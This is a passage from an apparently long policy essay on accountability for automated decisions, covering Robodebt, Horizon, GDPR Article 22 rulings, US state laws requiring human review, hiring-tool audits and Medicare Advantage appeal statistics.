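The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte won the election two months later and stayed in office. Prosecutors declined to pursue the tax administration, partly because Dutch law gives state bodies immunity from prosecution in such matters.

In Britain, police were focusing on 15 suspects in late 2026 and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, Rowe writes in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. Prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge anyone, more than 20 years after the first wrongful convictions. The police had said they would need 210 investigators to finish their files by late 2027 or early 2028, but they had 135.

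### Did a human decider secure accountability?

Horizon is the clearest evidence against the claim that a human decider is enough. Every prosecution had an investigator, a lawyer and a judge whom the accused could name. Yet for years the subpostmasters took the blame for the software's failures, much as pilots do in Elish's account of moral crumple zones. The officials' involvement may have made the accusations harder to challenge, because a conviction carries more authority than a computer's balance.

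Human judgement did make some difference. The lawyers in Canberra and The Hague understood the problem, and so did the tribunal members who overturned Robodebts. They could question the rule as well as its application, and they had information beyond the system's output. The Dutch officials who received unexplained risk scores had much less information. But the lawyers could only advise, and each tribunal decision settled only one person's debt. Everyone else went unprotected for years because nobody with authority over the whole scheme acted on what the reviewers had found.

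The cases are equally a problem for critics who expect institutions to answer for their systems when no human makes the decisions. All four institutions eventually paid compensation, and the Australian government lost far more money than it had hoped to save. But they answered because victims sued, journalists kept reporting and politicians came under pressure. Ministers, auditors, ombudsmen and courts already existed when these schemes began, and any of them could in principle have intervened earlier.

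None of the four cases fits Matthias's idea of a responsibility gap very well. Income averaging is simple arithmetic, and the people in charge of Robodebt had legal advice about it. Finding out who had approved the scheme did not require explaining a neural network. Holding officials to account still took a long time, even though the method could be worked out on paper. A forum will probably find it harder when officials can honestly say that they didn't know why the system accused someone.

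## Laws that require a human decision or human review

Legislators and courts have barred software from deciding certain questions about people on its own. These rules are evidence of lawmakers' reasons, though they can't establish that human review works. The details of a rule are often better evidence of those reasons than the speeches made for it. A legislator who only wanted fewer errors would exempt systems that make fewer errors than their reviewers. One who wanted people to be able to contest decisions would ensure that they are told about a decision, can present their own facts and can reach someone able to change the result. One who thought dignity requires a human decision-maker would mandate one even when nobody had complained.

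### Europe's rule against solely automated decisions

The European Union's data protection directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for example as borrowers or employees. Explaining an earlier draft in 1992, the European Commission worried that officials might give a machine's result too much weight because it looks objective, and abdicate their own responsibility. Under the directive, a company could automate a decision about a contract without further safeguards if it granted the customer's request. Otherwise it had to protect the customer's interests, for instance by letting him give his point of view.

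The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the directive in 2018, keeps this right in Article 22. It allows solely automated decisions only when they are necessary for a contract, when a law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. European regulators add in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement, and that the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

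The prohibition on automated decisions is the part of European law closest to the dignity argument, because it applies however accurate the system is. But the person affected can waive it and a legislature can set it aside, in which case the person is left with ways to contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must oblige organisations to minimise the risk of errors and, separately, give people a right to human intervention. It didn't consider what should happen if the intervention causes errors.

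### When a score is the decision

The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay loans. A woman identified as OQ could not get a loan after SCHUFA passed negative information about her to a lender. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights secret and said its clients made the actual decisions. A German court had found that banks turn down almost everyone whose score is too low. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

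The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because the bank would owe OQ an explanation it couldn't give and SCHUFA, which could give one, would owe her nothing. This argument concerns people's ability to contest decisions, but it also makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by placing an employee between the score and the customer.

The test in the SCHUFA ruling is how much the outcome depends on the score, whether or not that reliance is justified. A bank may nearly always follow a score because it has learned that the score is usually right or because it has stopped checking, and the ruling appears to treat the score as a decision in both cases. This also divides power awkwardly, because someone at SCHUFA could reconsider the score but couldn't grant the loan.

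The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in the case of CK, an Austrian woman. A phone company had refused her a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

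The Court said the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view and contest the decision. The firm must therefore describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in terms CK can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. If the firm says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, a regulator or court must see the information and decide how much she can have.

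The ruling requires an explanation of the principles actually applied, which excludes plausible reasons that don't match the calculation. This matters to someone like CK, who couldn't challenge the real assessment while she had only a flattering one. But the ruling doesn't guarantee her a quick answer. An Austrian court had already decided in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her more information or a proper reason for withholding it. The authority responsible for enforcing that decision then turned her down, although the firm had given her nothing more.

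### Supervising a system and answering complaints

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats human involvement as a matter of product safety. Article 14 requires companies that supply high-risk systems, including many used for benefits, hiring and credit, to design them for human oversight. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

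Article 14 aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it treats human oversight as a means to better outcomes. It generally doesn't require anyone to examine each case, so in Baum and Laux's terms, a switch may be enough without a gate. The exception is remote identification by face or other bodily features, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police and border work. Legislators have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for systems classed by their use, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

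Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, if a decision based on certain high-risk systems harms a person's health, safety or rights, the organisation must, at her request, explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even when a human made the final decision. She can use the explanation to challenge the decision, but the article does not require anyone to review it.

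The Digital Services Act of 2022 allows online platforms to use software alone to delete a post or suspend an account, but they must then offer a free complaints procedure. Under Article 20(6), platforms must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The word "supervision" leaves room for software to do most of the reviewing. People who reported a post that the platform left up can also complain.

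### From prohibition to permission

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A decision counts as solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it. The Act keeps the means of objecting but drops the presumption that a person should normally make significant decisions.

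The European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. At present a customer can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if the company's staff could have made the decision. The proposal would let the company automate the decision anyway, subject to the existing safeguards. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new wording moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

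EU governments were revising the draft in February 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). By June the two halves of the package had "diverged sharply", according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on the AI half in May, but the change to Article 22 was still a proposal in June.

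### A judge's own reasons

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. One of its best-known rulings is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered his COMPAS scores. He argued that he couldn't test the scores' accuracy while the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret, and that because the scores were based on groups of people, using them denied him an individual sentence.

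The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, noting that Loomis could at least check the facts that went into the scores. But it said judges may not treat a score as decisive and must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. It also required reports containing the scores to include a warning to judges about the scores' limitations, including that they describe groups and not individuals.

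The court cared about accuracy. It allowed COMPAS to take a defendant's sex into account because this improves its predictions, and it expected judges to disregard a score that didn't fit the person. But it objected to a decisive score because that would violate the right to an individualised sentence, and better predictions wouldn't obviously fix that. The safeguard is easy to satisfy on paper, because a judge can nearly always cite the offence and the defendant's record, even if she wouldn't have chosen prison without the score.

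### California's rule on dismissals

From 1 July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The governor signed the law, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. Under its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer relying primarily on a system's output must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't do so, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

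The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in June, justifies human oversight mainly as a guard against errors and bias. It cites, for example, a company whose cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, which cost some drivers their bonuses. Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, said that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans", a reason that doesn't depend on error rates.

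The June version of the bill required the reviewer to investigate independently, but the final law lets her use the same data as the system. She may then mistake a second look at the same evidence for independent confirmation, as the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study did. The value of her review depends on the data. Footage from a van would show the other car cutting in. A task log would confirm that an employee completed little work on Tuesday, but it wouldn't show that she spent the day helping an injured colleague.

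She could explain that herself, but the law doesn't require the employer to hear from her first. It requires a written notice when the employer tells her of the decision, contact details for a person who can tell her more, and a description of her data if she asks. The law therefore does more to catch errors than to let employees be heard. It also helps with accountability, because if someone shows in a legal case that the employer used a system for the decision, the employer must prove that it complied or did not rely primarily on the system.

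Critics of mandatory review have less to object to here than in most cases. The reviewer can stop a dismissal that is based on the system's output, but this power doesn't let her dismiss someone the system would have kept. The only error she can add is to keep an employee who should have been dismissed. Such errors mostly harm the employer, though they may also harm colleagues or customers.

### Appeals from companies' decisions

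California's privacy regulator has separate rules for businesses that use automated systems for significant decisions about work, credit, housing, education or health care. The rules cover a system only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. From January 2027, a business must let people either opt out of such a system or appeal its decision to a qualified person, and the business can choose which to offer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output, consider what the person appealing submits and have the power to change the decision. An appeal suits people who are content with an automated decision unless it goes against them, but those who want a human to decide from the start would be better served by an opt-out.

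Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to manage the risk of discrimination and assess the impact of high-risk systems. Before most of those duties took effect, legislators replaced it with SB 26-189, which Mondaq's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes as a shift from broad governance and impact assessments to disclosures, correction and human review. One supporter, quoted in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, said that people denied a home or a job deserve to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes.

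Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. If an automated system materially influenced an adverse decision, the company must explain the decision within 30 days. The person affected can then ask the company to correct wrong data and provide "meaningful human review". The reviewer needs training, access to the main factors behind the output and authority to override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available relevant primary evidence and must not "default to the system output".

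That last condition sensibly guards against rubber-stamping, but it could be difficult for a reviewer who has learned that the system is usually right. The attorney general must adopt rules on human review by January 2027, and could explain how reviewers may give weight to a good system without defaulting to it.

The right also has gaps. A company must offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the test in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts also consider the burden of a safeguard, but they weigh it against the errors the safeguard would prevent. A claimant can demand the correction of a false savings figure but not of a prediction or score. The law excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, so it might not cover a system like MiDAS. People can't sue under the new rules. Only the attorney general can enforce them, usually after giving the company 60 days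 to fix the violation. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work, assuming that the attorney general's department would need an extra two-fifths of one full-time employee.

### Which cases reach a person

The laws differ most in what triggers the involvement of a person:

| Rule | When a person must be involved | Main purpose its design serves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Always, unless an exception applies, and then on request | Dignity, then contestation |
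| AI Act, Article 14 | While the system is in use | Preventing harm |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | After a complaint | Contestation |
| Britain's 2025 act | On request | Contestation |
| *Loomis* | In every sentence | An individual decision |
| California's SB 947 | In every dismissal or disciplinary decision based mainly on a system | Catching errors |
| California's privacy rules | On request, by opt-out or appeal | Choice or contestation |
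| Colorado's SB 26-189 | On request, after an adverse decision | Contestation |

The trigger can decide whether review adds errors or removes them. In the opening section's invented agency, the system refuses 230 of every 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrongly, and wrongly pays another 20. Suppose that reviewers correct 25% of the wrong decisions they see and spoil 3.125% of the right ones, as in the worked example of the critics' argument. Suppose also that when review is on request, one refused claimant in ten asks for it, whether or not the refusal was correct:

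| Who gets a review | Reviews per 1,000 claims | Wrong refusals reviewed | Effect on errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every claimant | 1,000 | 50 | About 12 more |
| Everyone refused | 230 | 50 | About 7 fewer |
| Refused claimants who ask | 23 | 5 | About 1 fewer |

The same reviewers make the agency less accurate under the first rule and more accurate under the second, because errors are much more common among the refusals. Review on request takes little work and does no harm in this example, but it leaves 45 wrong refusals in place. It would correct more of them if people who were wrongly refused were more likely to ask for review. Michigan's experience is discouraging, because many of the people MiDAS wrongly accused never appealed.

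The figures would change if reviewers upheld too many unfounded complaints, as Huq fears. The figures also leave out what a hearing is worth to the claimant. Someone who thinks respect requires a human to decide every case won't be satisfied with the second rule, and someone who values the choice may prefer the third.

### The comparison these rules leave out

None of these duties to involve a person depends on whether the reviewer is more accurate than the system, though some provisions come close to that test. California's privacy rules excuse an employer from offering the opt-out for certain hiring decisions if its system works for its purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, even if a recruiter would do better. Colorado's 2024 law would have excused companies from offering an appeal that wasn't in the person's interest, for example when delay might endanger her life. The AI Act requires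 high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy and human oversight, but it doesn't compare the system's accuracy with the overseer's.

One explanation is that lawmakers value the chance to contest a decision even if contesting it corrects nothing. Another is that they took for granted that reviewers improve decisions, the kind of assumption Ben Green criticises in his survey of human oversight policies. The California committee's analysis fits the second explanation better, because it bases the need for a human check on the failures of automated systems. The European rulings on explanation fit the first somewhat better, though people also contest decisions to correct them.

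Legislatures also have a practical reason to leave the comparison out. A legislature writing one rule for thousands of employers and lenders can't know how each system performs against each company's staff, and a company that wanted to avoid paying reviewers would have a reason to overstate its system's performance. To find out, someone would have to test the system and the staff on the same cases. Colorado's law requires companies to keep compliance records for three years, but it doesn't expressly require them to record how often reviewers changed a decision or whether those changes were right.

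## Holding the institution answerable instead of a person in each case

Compared with the law it replaced, Colorado's new AI law puts less weight on assessing systems and more on correcting data and reviewing individual decisions. Some scholars would instead make an organisation answer for choosing, testing and running a system, rather than rely on a person to catch its mistakes case by case. In Bovens's terms, the organisation would still have to explain itself to a forum that can judge it and impose consequences.

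### Green's objections to human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require officials to keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found them by searching recent legislation, academic papers and news stories, so they aren't a random sample. But they include the GDPR, *Loomis* and Canada's rules for federal agencies.

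Green first objects that people can't do what these policies ask of them. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions. He argues that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one. For example, police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system thought the matches were right three times as often as they were. Training reduces this kind of over-reliance but doesn't remove it.

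The bail studies largely support Green, since most of the judges in Angelova's study did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. But some did better, and Green cites child-welfare workers who often noticed faulty scores. The evidence justifies making an agency prove that its reviewers help, but it doesn't show that reviewers never can.

Green also objects that human oversight protects bad systems and the people who chose them. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief and the suppliers should have been held accountable for the system being used at all.

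Detroit is a good example of leaders shifting blame, but it doesn't show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt worse systems. Testing that would require comparing what agencies buy with and without such rules.

In place of these policies, Green proposes two stages. An agency must first justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. Some uses, such as police facial recognition, he would ban outright. For the rest, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far independent tests show that the algorithm can be trusted:

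| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, using the algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must test the combination, preferably on members of the public first and then on its own staff. The public or an elected body must then approve the plan before the agency can go ahead.

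In the top left cell, Green agrees with the critics of mandatory review and warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. Everywhere else he leaves most of the deciding to people. How much people decide therefore depends largely on who judges how much discretion a decision needs. Huq would put bail in the left-hand column because he sees it as a prediction, while Solove and Matsumi would put it in the right-hand column.

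### Approval before use

Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. A department must publish a report on the technology's purpose and possible effects, which the council discusses in public before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and answers them.

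Approval by a council provides all three parts of accountability. Councillors get an explanation in the report, judge the system by voting, and can refuse permission before it has harmed anyone. But they can only judge what the report includes. For example, Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt based on a proposal that didn't mention income averaging.

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city's use of Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare and recommends to caseworkers who is eligible. The city's aldermen rely on risk assessments to approve or reject such systems before use. Avola's assessment included a question about which error measures the city had used. The answer was that errors happen, but are "so marginal that no number can be attached". An alderman relying on that answer could not have known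 whether Avola made fewer mistakes than caseworkers working without it.

The city's staff attributed such gaps to a lack of time and expertise. Green's experiments would require far more of both, and a small city may be unable to run them. A national body could test a widely used product once for everyone, but each city would still have to find out how its own caseworkers respond to it.

### What a public register shows

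The same city publishes a register of its algorithms, which covered 18 systems in use and two retired ones. The entry for Avola lists its data sources and legal basis, explains how to complain, and says a caseworker always has the final say. It also mentions that the city carried out two impact assessments, but omits their findings.

A register gives part of an explanation and leaves judgement and consequences to whoever reads it. De Troya and colleagues asked eight people to help examine this one: four from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman's office and two from campaign groups. Six of them drew in what was missing from a map of the people and organisations around Avola. The researchers then used the maps to work out how a wrong refusal could get past every safeguard:

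1. A government database holds out-of-date information about a claimant, so Avola finds her ineligible.
2. The caseworker accepts this. He may believe that the software simply applies the law, or he may be short of time and reluctant to write the justification that colleagues check whenever someone departs from its advice.
3. She complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for her case. Nobody at the city tracks error rates, so nobody notices that others have had the same problem.
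4. She turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the city tested Avola. The documents mention "legal tests" but don't describe them.
5. A campaign group considers going to court, but has no evidence that the software is faulty.

These scenarios are hypothetical; the researchers observed no wrongful refusals and found no evidence of rights violations in the documents they saw. The scenarios are still useful because they show that several safeguards need the same missing information. Suppose the city lists four safeguards, each of which catches half of the errors that reach it. If they work independently, only one error in sixteen gets through. If they all fail for the same reason, nearly half could get through, although the city's list would be the same.

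Registers may do more good inside an organisation. De Troya and colleagues cite research suggesting that compiling one makes officials review their systems and the risks. That makes the omission of Avola's error rate easier to correct, if someone with authority asks for the figure.

### Audits and New York's hiring law

An independent auditor can examine records that no applicant will ever see. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an outsider audit them for bias every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the tool. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. For tools that select or reject people, the auditor's main calculation is

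impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the auditor to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that rejected applicants at random would score close to 1 for every group. The audit therefore tests for discrimination but doesn't show whether the tool makes fewer mistakes than a recruiter.

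Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers, and they found reports from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. When a report is missing, an outsider can't tell whether the employer broke the law, doesn't use such a tool, or decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because recruiters have enough say. In the last case, the recruiters' involvement lets the employer avoid the audit.

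A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that wasn't complying, while state auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, which isn't surprising, since applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know the employer used.

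An auditor can also do careful work on the wrong subject. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that a review at the American insurer UnitedHealth found minor problems in how the company writes its policies on which treatments to cover. The review didn't evaluate how the company applies those policies when it refuses coverage, which is what a patient who was refused would want to know.

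### Paying without finding a culprit

A legislature can make an organisation pay for wrong decisions even if nobody proves that an employee was careless, including when the programmer, the analyst and the manager all have good excuses. The European Union has taken a step in this direction with its revised product liability rules, which count software as a product and apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by defective software won't have to show that the manufacturer was at fault. But the rules cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not a wrongly refused benefit or job.

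Liability supplies judgement and consequences, and a court case may force out an explanation. How much care it encourages depends on how many errors come to light. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a claimant $600, and only one victim in ten ever proves her case. An agency that pays $600 each time loses an average of $60 per wrong refusal, so preventing one is worth only $60 to its budget. The legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out the standard correction, which is to raise the payment to

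harm ÷ probability of having to pay

That is $6,000 here, so the one successful claimant would receive ten times her loss while the other nine got nothing. A fairer arrangement might pay her $600 and put the rest towards finding the others. This remedy also works better on companies than on public bodies, because taxpayers pay for an agency's mistakes.

A compensation fund can pay victims without their having to sue the producer. Since 1988 the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund, whether or not the manufacturer was negligent. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease the vaccine prevents. Such a fund is good at getting money to people, but under a flat tax a careful producer contributes at the same rate as a careless one. A fund for automated decisions could charge each organisation according to its error rate, but someone would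 first have to measure that rate. A claimant who receives money from a fund or a fixed payment still doesn't learn why the agency refused her.

### Refusals that nobody appeals

An appeal can give the person affected an explanation, a judgement and a remedy, but only if someone files one. Some of the best figures on this come from Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that cover many older Americans and require advance approval for certain treatments. Some insurers use AI to handle these requests, but the figures don't separate automated decisions from others, so they are evidence only about appeals in general.

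According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those they appealed. That is roughly 380,000 reversals, while 3.6 million refusals were never appealed.

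Nobody knows how many of those 3.6 million were wrong. If *q* is the share of uncontested refusals that an insurer would have reversed on appeal, the share of all refusals open to reversal is

0.115 × 0.807 + 0.885 × *q* = 0.093 + 0.885 × *q*

If everyone with a case appealed, *q* is zero and about 9% of refusals were open to reversal. If the people who gave up had cases as strong as the ones that were appealed, the figure is about 81%. With a *q* of 0.2, it would be 27%, and appeals would have corrected only about a third of those refusals. A reversal doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied later, as KFF notes.

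A low appeal rate also weakens the incentive to decide correctly. An insurer that wrongly refused 1,000 treatments would pay for 93 of them if patients appealed and won at the 2024 rates.

The success rate alone says little about how many refusals were wrong, as federal figures for care after a hospital stay illustrate. The inspector general of the US health department examined decisions by 19 large Medicare Advantage insurers in June 2024. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports the results for long-term hospitals and rehabilitation, and HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People*, a blog post hostile to the insurers, reports those for nursing facilities:

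| Care requested | Requests refused | Appealed refusals overturned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term hospital | 65% | 36% |
| Rehabilitation facility | 54% | 43% |
| Nursing facility | 12% | 95% |

Insurers refused nursing care least often and reversed those refusals most often, yet patients appealed only 18% of them. EIN Presswire's *HHS OIG reports highlight MA insurer denials for long-term care, rehab services* adds that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing requests, and that insurers overturned 97% of its refusals that patients appealed. The inspector general could not tell from the data how many refusals were improper. Patients who appealed usually waited in hospital for the decision, often for five or six days, so even a successful appeal delayed the next stage of their care.

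Newer figures don't show how many people appeal, because insurers now have to publish the share of appeals that succeed but not the appeal rate. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that 67% of appeals to the largest Medicare Advantage insurers succeeded in 2025, counting only non-urgent requests. Without the appeal rate, readers can't tell whether an insurer's appeals system helps many people or hardly any.

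Automatic outside review may make appeals work better in Medicare Advantage, where a case goes to an independent reviewer whenever the insurer upholds its own refusal. Two other kinds of American health insurance have no such step, and appeals there succeeded less often, at rates of 47% and 43%. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers consider the first appeal more carefully. That is plausible, though the three markets also serve different patients.

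### Someone to hear and answer

Suppose the council has approved the system, an auditor has confirmed its error rate, and a fund has paid the housing claimant for the months she went without her benefit. She may still feel that nobody has dealt with her. The auditor treated the refusal of her claim as one entry in a sample. The council heard from the public before it voted, but she had nothing to complain about yet.

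The computer scientist Austin Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that reviewers carry the responsibility without the power, and that the executives who run a system should answer for it. But he also thinks people want a human involved because they want decisions that someone can justify to them in conversation. He concludes that automated decisions have no place in high-risk settings until the systems can deliberate with people on their own terms.

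His conclusion goes further than his argument. The person who justifies a decision doesn't have to be the one who made it, just as a minister can defend a policy that someone else wrote. An agency could appoint an official to meet anyone it has wrongly refused, listen to what happened, explain the error and apologise on its behalf. This official would need the power to reopen the case, or the meeting would only calm people down. Susienka would still object that nobody took responsibility for the claimant when the decision was made, which a later meeting can't change.

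An ombudsman is the existing institution that comes closest to doing this job. Dutch city councils appoint municipal ombudsmen, and the city has to cooperate with their investigations, though they depend largely on persuasion and publicity to get results. The two ombudsman staff in the Avola study found the map of little use. One said their work was about "the human interest", and the other said the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. If a city automated that meeting, an ombudsman might be the first person a claimant spoke to, and most claimants would never reach one.

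### Designs that combine the two

An organisation can let software approve requests and leave refusals to people. American health insurers have moved in this direction, pledging in 2025 to give more approvals in real time by 2027, according to KFF. Federal rules already require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a Medicare Advantage refusal on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. This design involves a person in every refusal, as defenders of human involvement want, while giving critics fast decisions in most cases. Because people review only refusals, their review cannot add wrong ones.

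Medicare already had this rule, yet insurers overturned four-fifths of the refusals that were appealed. Doctors can also sign refusals after very little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of more than 300,000 refusals to pay.

Another design offers review to anyone who asks and publishes how accurate the reviewers are. Independent assessors would judge whether the system or the reviewer was right in a sample of the decisions that reviewers changed, without knowing which answer came from whom. A claimant could read, for example, that in a sample of 300 refusals reversed last year, the reviewer was right in 240. The agency would also have to check refusals that reviewers upheld, or reviewers could look accurate by reversing only the obvious mistakes.

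This design accepts the critics' view that people should know how review affects their chances and be free to decline it, and the defenders' view that people may choose a human even when the human is less accurate. The figures on review would need regular updating, because Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, reports that people who come to rely on a system can later miss even obvious errors. Spatola recommends testing reviewers after long exposure. Like any review on request, this design doesn't suit bail.

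Review on request has the same weakness as appeals, so an agency could add random checks of refusals that nobody has contested. These needn't cost much, because a small sample is enough. If reviewers examined 400 such refusals and found 20% of them wrong, the true figure would probably be within about four percentage points of that, however many refusals there were. A sample of this size would give a usable estimate of the unknown *q* for Medicare Advantage. Critics could accept the checks because nearly all decisions would still stand without review, and defenders could accept them because the agency would no longer assume that people who don't contest a refusal agree with it.

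But any one patient has only about a one in 9,000 chance of being among 400 people drawn from 3.6 million. Checking the sample protects everyone else only if the organisation has to act on the results, for instance by reopening every refusal based on the same mistake. Australia's tribunals had no power to require this over Robodebt.
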